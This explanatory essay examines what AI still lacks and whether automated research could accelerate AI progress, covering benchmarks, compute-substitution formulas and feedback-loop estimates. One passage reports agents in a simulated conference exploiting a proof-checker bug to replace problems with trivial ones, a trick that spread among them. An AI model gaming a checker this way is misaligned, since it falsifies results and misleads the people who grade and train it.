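**Sample efficiency** is how much a system learns from a given number of examples. Driving is the usual example. Transformer's reporter needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered over 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the system has had more than 100,000 times as much practice. This ratio exaggerates the gap in sample efficiency, because a person learning to drive has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo kept driving long after its system became usable.

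Developers compensate for models' poor sample efficiency with more examples, many of which they generate with simulators or other models. They also pay for the training only once, because every copy of the model shares the result. Poor sample efficiency therefore does the most harm where examples are scarce, such as when a model must learn one firm's unwritten habits or learn from experiments that take a year.

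**A world model** predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. LeCun's supporters say that language models lack a good one, because a model trained on every book about driving still can't drive. But predicting text well has required language models to form complex internal representations, so they may already contain a partial world model. Developers also connect them to simulators and code interpreters that work out the consequences of an action, though this helps only where somebody can build an accurate simulator. Separate world models already help to train self-driving cars, but so far agents can use them to test actions in advance only on fairly short, specific tasks.

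**Hierarchical planning** means breaking a goal into steps and those steps into smaller ones. Launching a product in a new country, for example, requires choosing a distributor, which requires a list of candidates, which requires a morning of phone calls. Language models are often unreliable on long tasks with many steps. The usual workaround is software that makes the model write a plan, assigns the parts to several agents and checks the results. METR's measurements of lengthening time horizons suggest that this ability is improving rather than absent, though METR's tasks come with clear instructions.

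**Reliability** is doing the same kind of task correctly nearly every time. Poor reliability can look like poor planning. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, it completes n independent steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it finishes 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy, or the ability to notice and repair mistakes, can thus look like a new ability to carry out long projects. To improve reliability, developers add automatic tests, repeated attempts and human review. These work best on verifiable tasks, whose results anyone can check quickly and cheaply.

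These abilities overlap so much that counting them is partly arbitrary. Sutskever would attribute most of the failures to poor generalisation, and if he is right, one discovery might fix several at once. But if each failure has its own cause, solving continual learning would still leave a system that plans badly.

### A checklist from 2025

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gaps directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their tests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Using adapted human psychological tests, they scored AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The tests for storing long-term memories, for instance, include recalling the gist of a story or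 film and still following a user's corrections in later sessions.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
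| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both sides can cite these scores. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and within about two and a half years its successor had made substantial progress on three of them, so a zero in one generation was weak evidence of a lasting barrier. But the fourth, long-term memory storage, stayed at zero while the total score doubled, as one would expect if an ingredient were missing.

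The total can mislead because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If the scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would get zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the checklist with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a few favourable ones. It also notes that the checklist measures breadth and doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. Sutskever thinks such transfer is what current systems lack.

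The scores are also old. GPT-5, which scored 57%, is a 2025 model, and several more capable models have appeared since. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still takes its figures from Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Barriers that fell

Those who disagree argue that people have often mistaken a temporary weakness for a permanent one. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that intelligence required hand-written rules. They asked doctors how to recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. Networks that learn from examples were out of favour then, but they eventually outperformed rule-based systems with far more data and compute. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and calls the belief that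 it can't produce superintelligence a hunch.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model of that name scored 30.2% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The low scores in March therefore didn't prove that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task.

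On the day of the September result, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI had designed features of this harness to manage what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, but the 37-point gap between the scores suggests that ordinary engineering can make up for much of a model's weakness in memory, at least within a game.

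FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43 between them, but the improvement is far too large for those changes to explain.

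Neither benchmark tests most of what the sceptics care about. A system can master an ARC-AGI-3 game and retain nothing from it a month later. FrontierMath's questions are chosen in advance and have definite answers, so it doesn't test research taste or the invention of new concepts. The results are strong evidence against broad claims that language models can't reason about unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence that a model could learn a profession by practising it.

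They also don't show that scaling alone was enough. Laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and a large jump might come from more compute, many small improvements, or an invention that outsiders would call a missing ingredient. Reasoning models raised the same difficulty earlier, since people can fairly call them either a new method or more of the old one.

### Additions or a new paradigm?

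Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the present recipe from a "paradigm shift" that would replace it, for example with a completely new architecture or training procedure. This distinction removes some of the disagreement. They report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe will not reach human-level AGI as it stands, but they regard much of what is missing, including continual learning and a nearly unlimited context, as evolutions. Large numbers of researchers are already working on these with the most advanced models. Genewein and colleagues think the present approach may develop fairly smoothly towards AGI as researchers add components, though they don't rule out the need for a paradigm shift.

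Genewein and colleagues worry most about problems that might come from training on large, ready-made datasets. A model that learns from records of people's decisions, for example, doesn't see everything those people knew. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug after reading a test result that the record leaves out. A model that imitates the doctor might guess that it should prescribe the drug, then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has the disease it treats. Models may invent facts for a similar reason, since the training text doesn't mark which statements are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues note that newer models have improved on all these problems, but nobody knows whether the improvement will continue.

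Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis they credit to Lerchner. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. The paper asks what a modern model could do if its training text were just as plentiful but contained only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an easier version of the test, in which the AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He said in 2025 that current systems would clearly fail it.

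The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because no single person could have got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries of observation and argument. A fair test would give the AI instruments, colleagues and time. Hassabis's version avoids most of this problem, but it requires the AI to match one of the greatest achievements in the history of physics, and AI could transform the economy without doing that.

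Better grading may be another missing ingredient, even though it isn't an ability of the model. To improve a system, developers need to tell better behaviour from worse, and this gets harder once the system outperforms its examiners. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents warned the others and tried to alert the organisers. If the agents had been trained on their scores, the training would have rewarded cheating.

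### What missing ingredients would mean for dates

Suppose that transformative AI needs three missing ingredients and that each takes researchers four years to find on average. Suppose also that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a discovery in the next month doesn't depend on how long the search has lasted. If researchers must find each ingredient before they can start looking for the next, the average total wait is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 years.

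If researchers search for all three at once, finding them takes about 7.3 years on average. With three searches under way, the first success takes an average of 4/3 years. The second takes another 4/2 years because two searches remain, and the last takes 4 more, for a total of 1.33 + 2 + 4 = 7.33 years. Doubling the rate of discovery halves every wait, so the average total falls to 6 years in sequence and about 3.7 in parallel.

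The times vary widely around these averages. In the parallel case, the probability of having all three after t years is (1 − e^(−t/4))^3, which is 25% after 4 years and 77% after 10. In the sequential case, the middle 80% of outcomes run from about 4 to 21 years. This range is close to Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person, though he gave no calculation.

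The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average wait in sequence | Average wait in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Three ingredients, four years each | 12 years | 7.3 years |
| Discovery rate doubled | 6 years | 3.7 years |
| Six ingredients instead of three | 24 years | 9.8 years |
| One discovery supplies all three | 4 years | 4 years |
| Each search takes exactly four years | 12 years | 4 years |
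| Parallel searches share one team's effort | 12 years | 12 years |

The number of missing ingredients matters a great deal if researchers have to find them in order, but much less if they can look for them at the same time. Order would matter if, for example, nobody could study long-range planning properly until systems had a lasting memory. If poor generalisation causes all the failures, only one ingredient is missing.

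The last row shows that the 7.3-year figure depends on having three full teams. If one team divides its effort equally, each search runs at a third of the speed, so the first success takes 4 years on average instead of 1.33. If the team moves everyone to the remaining searches after each success, the total is again 12 years. Searching in parallel saves time only if it brings in more research effort, or if a single search could not have used the whole team.

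The exponential distribution is also a strong assumption, because it implies that researchers learn nothing from earlier failures. If they make steady progress, the waits vary less, and the parallel case moves towards 4 years. The four-year average is invented, and there is little historical evidence for choosing a better figure. Workarounds such as notes and retrieval could shorten the list if they replace a missing ingredient well enough. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a discovery into a working product.

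Doubling the discovery rate may also take more than doubling the number of researchers, since they would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

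## Can more research effort make up for limited compute?

Laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments rather than for the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

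Two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares their stock-market filings with estimates of what their published models cost to train. Final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of arithmetic operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug code or wait between runs.

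If researchers knew in advance which ideas would work, they could skip most of the experiments and produce the same models for perhaps a tenth of the money. Nobody has such foresight, and some of the other spending, such as that on synthetic data, would still be necessary, but better judgement could in principle save a lot. The sums have also grown, with OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

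### What researchers expect

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had replaced every employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills and thought 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much research effort. The copies would run on additional chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

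Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra effort would not speed things up enormously. All five expected a speed-up far below 900-fold.

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time needed with 900 times the effort | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
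| Second | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
| Third | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| Fourth | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| Fifth | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. The fourth thought the first three years of progress would take less than four months and the pace would then drop, while the fifth expected it to rise.

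Much of the disagreement was about how much more researchers could do with the available chips if they planned better. The fifth researcher thought better-designed experiments would save 10% to 15%, while the fourth expected a speed-up of two to five times. One argument for a small gain was that good researchers already choose experiments well, and noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. But one researcher thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a team that found more of those could advance much faster with the same chips.

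More research effort would help small experiments most, since writing the code for them usually takes longer than running it. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide a model's training. It worked with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. They also answered before coding agents were widely used, so they were guessing about a way of working none of them had tried.

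### A formula for substitution

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it gives the pace of improvement in methods as

pace = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute and L is research effort, both measured relative to today, so K = L = 1 gives a pace of 1. The weight a measures how much compute matters at today's levels. With a = 0.5, a 1% increase in either input raises the pace by about 0.5%. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

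If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other. As effort grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so no number of researchers, however fast they think, could raise the pace more than 32-fold without more compute. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

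The table shows the pace when compute stays at today's level and a = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 2 times the effort | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

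Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that compute would soon stop an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but pointed out that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. They cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings from about 2 to 100.

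The interview answers are consistent with this. With 900 times the effort and a = 0.5, a pace of 2 implies a σ of about 0.5, and a pace of 20 implies about 0.93. All five researchers' answers implied that effort and compute are complements, though nobody asked them about σ, and the calculation treats faster thinking as equivalent to more people.

The ceiling also depends heavily on a, the weight given to compute. In a November 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that this weight is about two thirds. With ρ still at −0.2, this lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8. A weight of one third would raise it to 243. Whether the limit is 5 or 50 can therefore depend as much on the weight as on σ.

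### Reasons to doubt a low ceiling

Tom Davidson set out the case against a low ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first pointed out that economists usually estimate σ from other industries, where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research effort by many thousands. In every row of the table, doubling the effort gives a pace between 1.33 and 1.41, so a small measurement error could make a ceiling of 2 look like no ceiling.

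Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ. One explanation, which Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms need time to reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce may have nothing for the extra workers to do, but its owners can eventually design a production process that uses more people and fewer machines. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work within days or weeks. In the extreme case, they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no chips for the experiment. Nobody expects that to be practical, but it shows that a strict ceiling can't hold in the limit.

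Davidson's more practical reason is that researchers could get more from each experiment. They could stop failing runs early, test ideas on smaller models, or improve the software that lets a model use tools, which takes little compute. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save. Researchers could also switch between these options, so progress would stop only if the gains from all of them were tightly limited. Barnett documented many successful published innovations that needed little compute, which gives this argument some support.

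*TasteVal* (October 2026) tests part of this argument directly by measuring how efficiently AI models doing research use experiment compute. Claude Opus 5 used it more efficiently when it thought more. In one version, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) or the current experiment finished. It then used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as it did at its ordinary maximum setting, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no benefit. Even if the gain is real, it is worth paying for only where experiment compute is scarcer than the chips that run the model.

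The formula also counts only the quantity of effort, although a brilliant researcher may do things that ten ordinary ones can't. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these effects separately. In its model, more efficient AI supplies more research input from each chip, and more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do. It leaves the full role of experiment compute to later work.

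Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. He based that view partly on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant research effort could do, but it is still his opinion rather than independent evidence. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference in the early stages. The table only partly supports this, because with 1,000 times the effort, progress is 10 times as fast at one end of the range and 32 times as fast at the other. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI researchers could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

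Another objection starts from a hypothetical laboratory with today's chips but only a thousandth of today's research effort. If its managers assumed that both inputs mattered equally (a = 0.5) and that ρ was −0.4, they would calculate that no amount of extra effort could raise their pace more than 5.7-fold. Yet the same formula, measured from today's position, puts today's pace at about 200 times theirs. The managers would be wrong to set a at 0.5 because they had far too few researchers for their chips, and today's forecasters could be making the same mistake. Davidson replies that laboratories now pay a great deal for both talented people and chips, which suggests that neither is close to useless at the margin.

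History makes the objection stronger. By one rough guess, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while human effort grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs are in balance today and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been so scarce relative to research effort in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised the pace of progress by less than 2%. That is hard to believe of the years in which researchers developed AlexNet and the transformer. Davidson has accepted this as a strong argument against the simple version of the formula.

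This argument is weaker if K stands for the number of large experiments instead of the amount of compute. A laboratory may learn little about its next model from a test that uses a billionth of that model's compute. If so, useful tests must grow as final training runs grow, and a laboratory with many more chips may not be able to run any more of them. Davidson replies that the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than a decade ago, and that progress has not slowed. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but estimates of algorithmic progress are so uncertain that a considerable slowdown could have gone undetected.

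### What laboratories' spending reveals

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how laboratories respond to prices. If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will not.

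In their first specification, the laboratory combines research compute and staff directly. If it does so at the lowest cost, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

where K/H is research compute per employee, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the fitted line is σ, and it came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, laboratories used about 2.6% more compute per employee. Compute and effort look like strong substitutes.

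The second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. Whitfill and Wu define this number as the laboratory's research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. They estimate this version by adding training compute to the regression, which lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra research effort would achieve nothing without more experiments.

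An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation halves, wages stay the same, and a laboratory buys eight times as much research compute per employee. It seems to be switching readily to the cheaper input, which implies a σ of 3. Now suppose that frontier training runs also became ten times larger. An experiment at 1% of frontier size then takes ten times as many operations at half the price each, so it costs five times as much. The laboratory can now run only 0.8 times as many such experiments per employee. That is a small reduction for a fivefold increase in cost, and it implies a σ of about 0.14. Which estimate is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier, and records of spending and prices don't show whether they do.

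Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
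| Local wages used to isolate the effect of price | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the second column, but in the first, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold under which a ceiling appears. The first column's estimates may also be too high. If better methods let each chip do more useful experiments, compute has become cheaper than rental prices suggest. The same purchases would then be a response to a larger price change, so σ would be lower.

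The data on compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every laboratory in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, the input on which the second specification focuses, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The error would be harmless if the true ratio were constant, because the fitted constant would absorb it, but the ratio may well have changed as laboratories grew. It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as research, since Epoch AI's estimate implies that final training runs accounted for only about a sixth of the spending recorded as training compute.

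Whitfill and Wu make one argument for the second specification. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is evidence against the first specification, but it doesn't prove the second, since both could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the study inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review, also concludes that the evidence is mixed and that more data is needed.

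### When better methods stretch the chips

The substitution formula describes a single moment. It gives the pace for a certain amount of compute and effort, but says nothing about how discoveries change what those inputs can do later. Economists handle this with a model of idea production named after Jones. In Whitfill and Wu's version,

rate of improvement in A = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the methods and F is the substitution formula. The number φ captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, λ allows for people duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

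In their version, better methods allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, while the compute for experiments stays fixed. But as Davidson points out, methods that are twice as efficient could also let a laboratory run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs would then double, and F would double whatever the value of σ. There would still be a ceiling at any given time, but every improvement in methods would raise it. Whether progress could keep speeding up also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

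If experiments have to grow with the frontier, more efficient methods won't let a laboratory run more of them while it keeps enlarging its models. A better method reduces the compute needed for a small test and a full training run by the same factor, so if the laboratory uses the saving to train a larger model, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The laboratory could instead stop enlarging its models and study a fixed size with less and less compute, at least for a while. It would then have to hope that its findings still applied when it scaled up again.

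Some Jones-style models have no ceiling because they set σ to 1, so that F = K^a·L^(1 − a). With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute, ten times the research effort gives about 2.2 times the pace, and 1,000 times the effort gives 10 times the pace. The substitution formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.2 has a ceiling, but it also gives about 10 times the pace for 1,000 times the effort, so laboratories could increase their effort that much and still not know which model was right.

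### Experiments that could settle it

The obvious remedy is to vary the inputs deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues propose trials that randomly assign different amounts of research labour and experiment compute. Chance would decide which teams got more chips, so if those teams did better, it would not be because managers had given more chips to the best teams. Ho and Whitfill likewise suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

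A trial that only doubled a team's research effort would do little to distinguish low from high values of σ. With a = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the team's pace by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and chance variation in research progress could easily hide that difference. Ten times the effort multiplies the pace by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.6 if σ is 2.58, a difference that a moderately sized trial could probably detect. But few laboratories would give randomly chosen teams ten times as many people.

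Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper way to test this, using AI agents. An experimenter could give hundreds of copies of an agent different allowances for thinking and for experiments, and compare their results. *TasteVal* already varies the amount of thinking, but a full trial would vary both allowances over a wide range. The results would apply first to the agents tested, and a more capable generation might make better use of the same chips.

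Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying research managers, which would be even cheaper. Managers could estimate, for example, how much extra compute would make up for losing a tenth of their team. They make such choices in their work, but their answers would still be opinions, mostly about small changes from the current balance of staff and compute.

Short trials of any kind have trouble measuring the outcome. If a couple of inventions produced most of the past gain in efficiency, a trial of a few months will probably include nothing comparable. It would measure how effort and compute combine to produce small improvements, and the mix that produces an invention as important as the transformer could be quite different.

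Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, and settling that requires a different kind of test. Ho and Whitfill propose scaling experiments, which check whether methods that succeeded in small models still help in much larger ones. If most of them do, extra research effort can replace a good deal of compute. But running this test at the frontier would require enough chips for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

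## Could automated research keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips?

A laboratory that finds a more efficient way to train AI gets a more capable model from the same chips. If that model does AI research, it finds the next improvement sooner than its predecessor would have. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. If better models speed up research by more than this growing difficulty slows it, progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips, which is self-sustaining acceleration. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows down, though it may still be rapid for years.

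Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the help must be, and made a rough estimate of how strong it is now.

### The feedback condition

If research adds D to algorithmic efficiency A in a year, efficiency grows at the rate D/A. When A rises by 1%, this growth rate increases only if D rises by more than 1%.

A 1% rise in A changes D in two ways. It makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, which changes D by φ per cent, the same φ as in the Jones model. It also makes AI more capable. Suppose capability rises by c per cent, each 1% of capability adds h per cent to research input, and each 1% of research input adds λ per cent to D. Then the more capable AI raises D by λ·h·c per cent, and progress speeds up by itself if

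φ + λ·h·c > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

[λ/(1 − φ)] × h × c > 1

The part in square brackets is the return to research. Estimating it doesn't require separate values for λ and φ. If efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A, then D must grow at that rate too. With research input growing at the rate g_R, this means g_A = φ·g_A + λ·g_R. The return is therefore λ/(1 − φ) = g_A/g_R, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

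The division by 1 − φ assumes that φ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three terms. Suppose a laboratory hires enough people to raise its efficiency by 1% in the long run even if its AI did not improve. If the loop's strength is 0.5, better AI adds another 0.5%, which adds a further 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. At a strength of 0.9 the total is 10%, and at 1 or more it has no limit.

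### A first estimate

Cunningham and colleagues base the return to research on the older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers and experiment compute at the leading labs have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

They measure capability in ECI points. Multiplying training compute by 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, adds about 6.5 points. If better methods raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute, c is also about 6.5. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if h is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

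There is almost no direct evidence on h, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The loop's strength is then 1 × (ln 4/16) × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the required level.

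Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is the engineers' own estimate. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, the loop would have been at the threshold during that period. The team expects h to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

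### What counts as research input?

A higher estimate of the return could reverse the conclusion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. With a return of 1.9, the required gain per ECI point falls to 1/(1.9 × 6.5), or about 8%, so the estimated gain of 9% would be enough.

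Both papers measure these returns with the ratio g_A/g_R, but they define research input differently. Ho and Whitfill's headline figures use the number of published papers in each field. The compute behind a typical paper grew along with that number, so some of the progress attributed to researchers also depended on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues count experiment compute as part of the input.

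Ho and Whitfill also calculated the growth of research input from OpenAI's staff and compute, which is much closer to the other definition. In logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. Giving compute a weight of 0.67, the return is

1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is almost the same as the return of 1 in the first estimate, so the two estimates appear to disagree mostly because one leaves compute out of the input. Putting 1.9 into Cunningham and colleagues' condition without allowing for that would be a mistake.

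The 0.96 estimate could still be too low. OpenAI builds on research done elsewhere, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Counting them would lower the estimated growth of research input and so raise the estimated return.

The larger problem arises when the stock of chips stops growing. With a weight of two thirds on compute and σ set to 1 in the substitution formula, a 1% rise in research effort raises research input by only a third of a per cent. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimated returns by three, which puts every one of them below 1. The same correction matters for the fourfold gain at Anthropic, which was a gain in people's productivity. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in research input tends to be smaller. If labour makes up a third of research input, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises that input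 by only about 60%, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

The table starts from the first estimate and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The twofold gain is the top of the range METR found in a 2026 survey of technical workers.

| Assumption | Gain required per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 0.56 |
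| Return to research of 1.2 | 13% | 0.68 |
| Return to research of 1.9 | 8% | 1.07 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year | 23% | 0.38 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research input | 15% | 0.19 |
| A twofold gain that applies only to labour | 15% | 0.09 |

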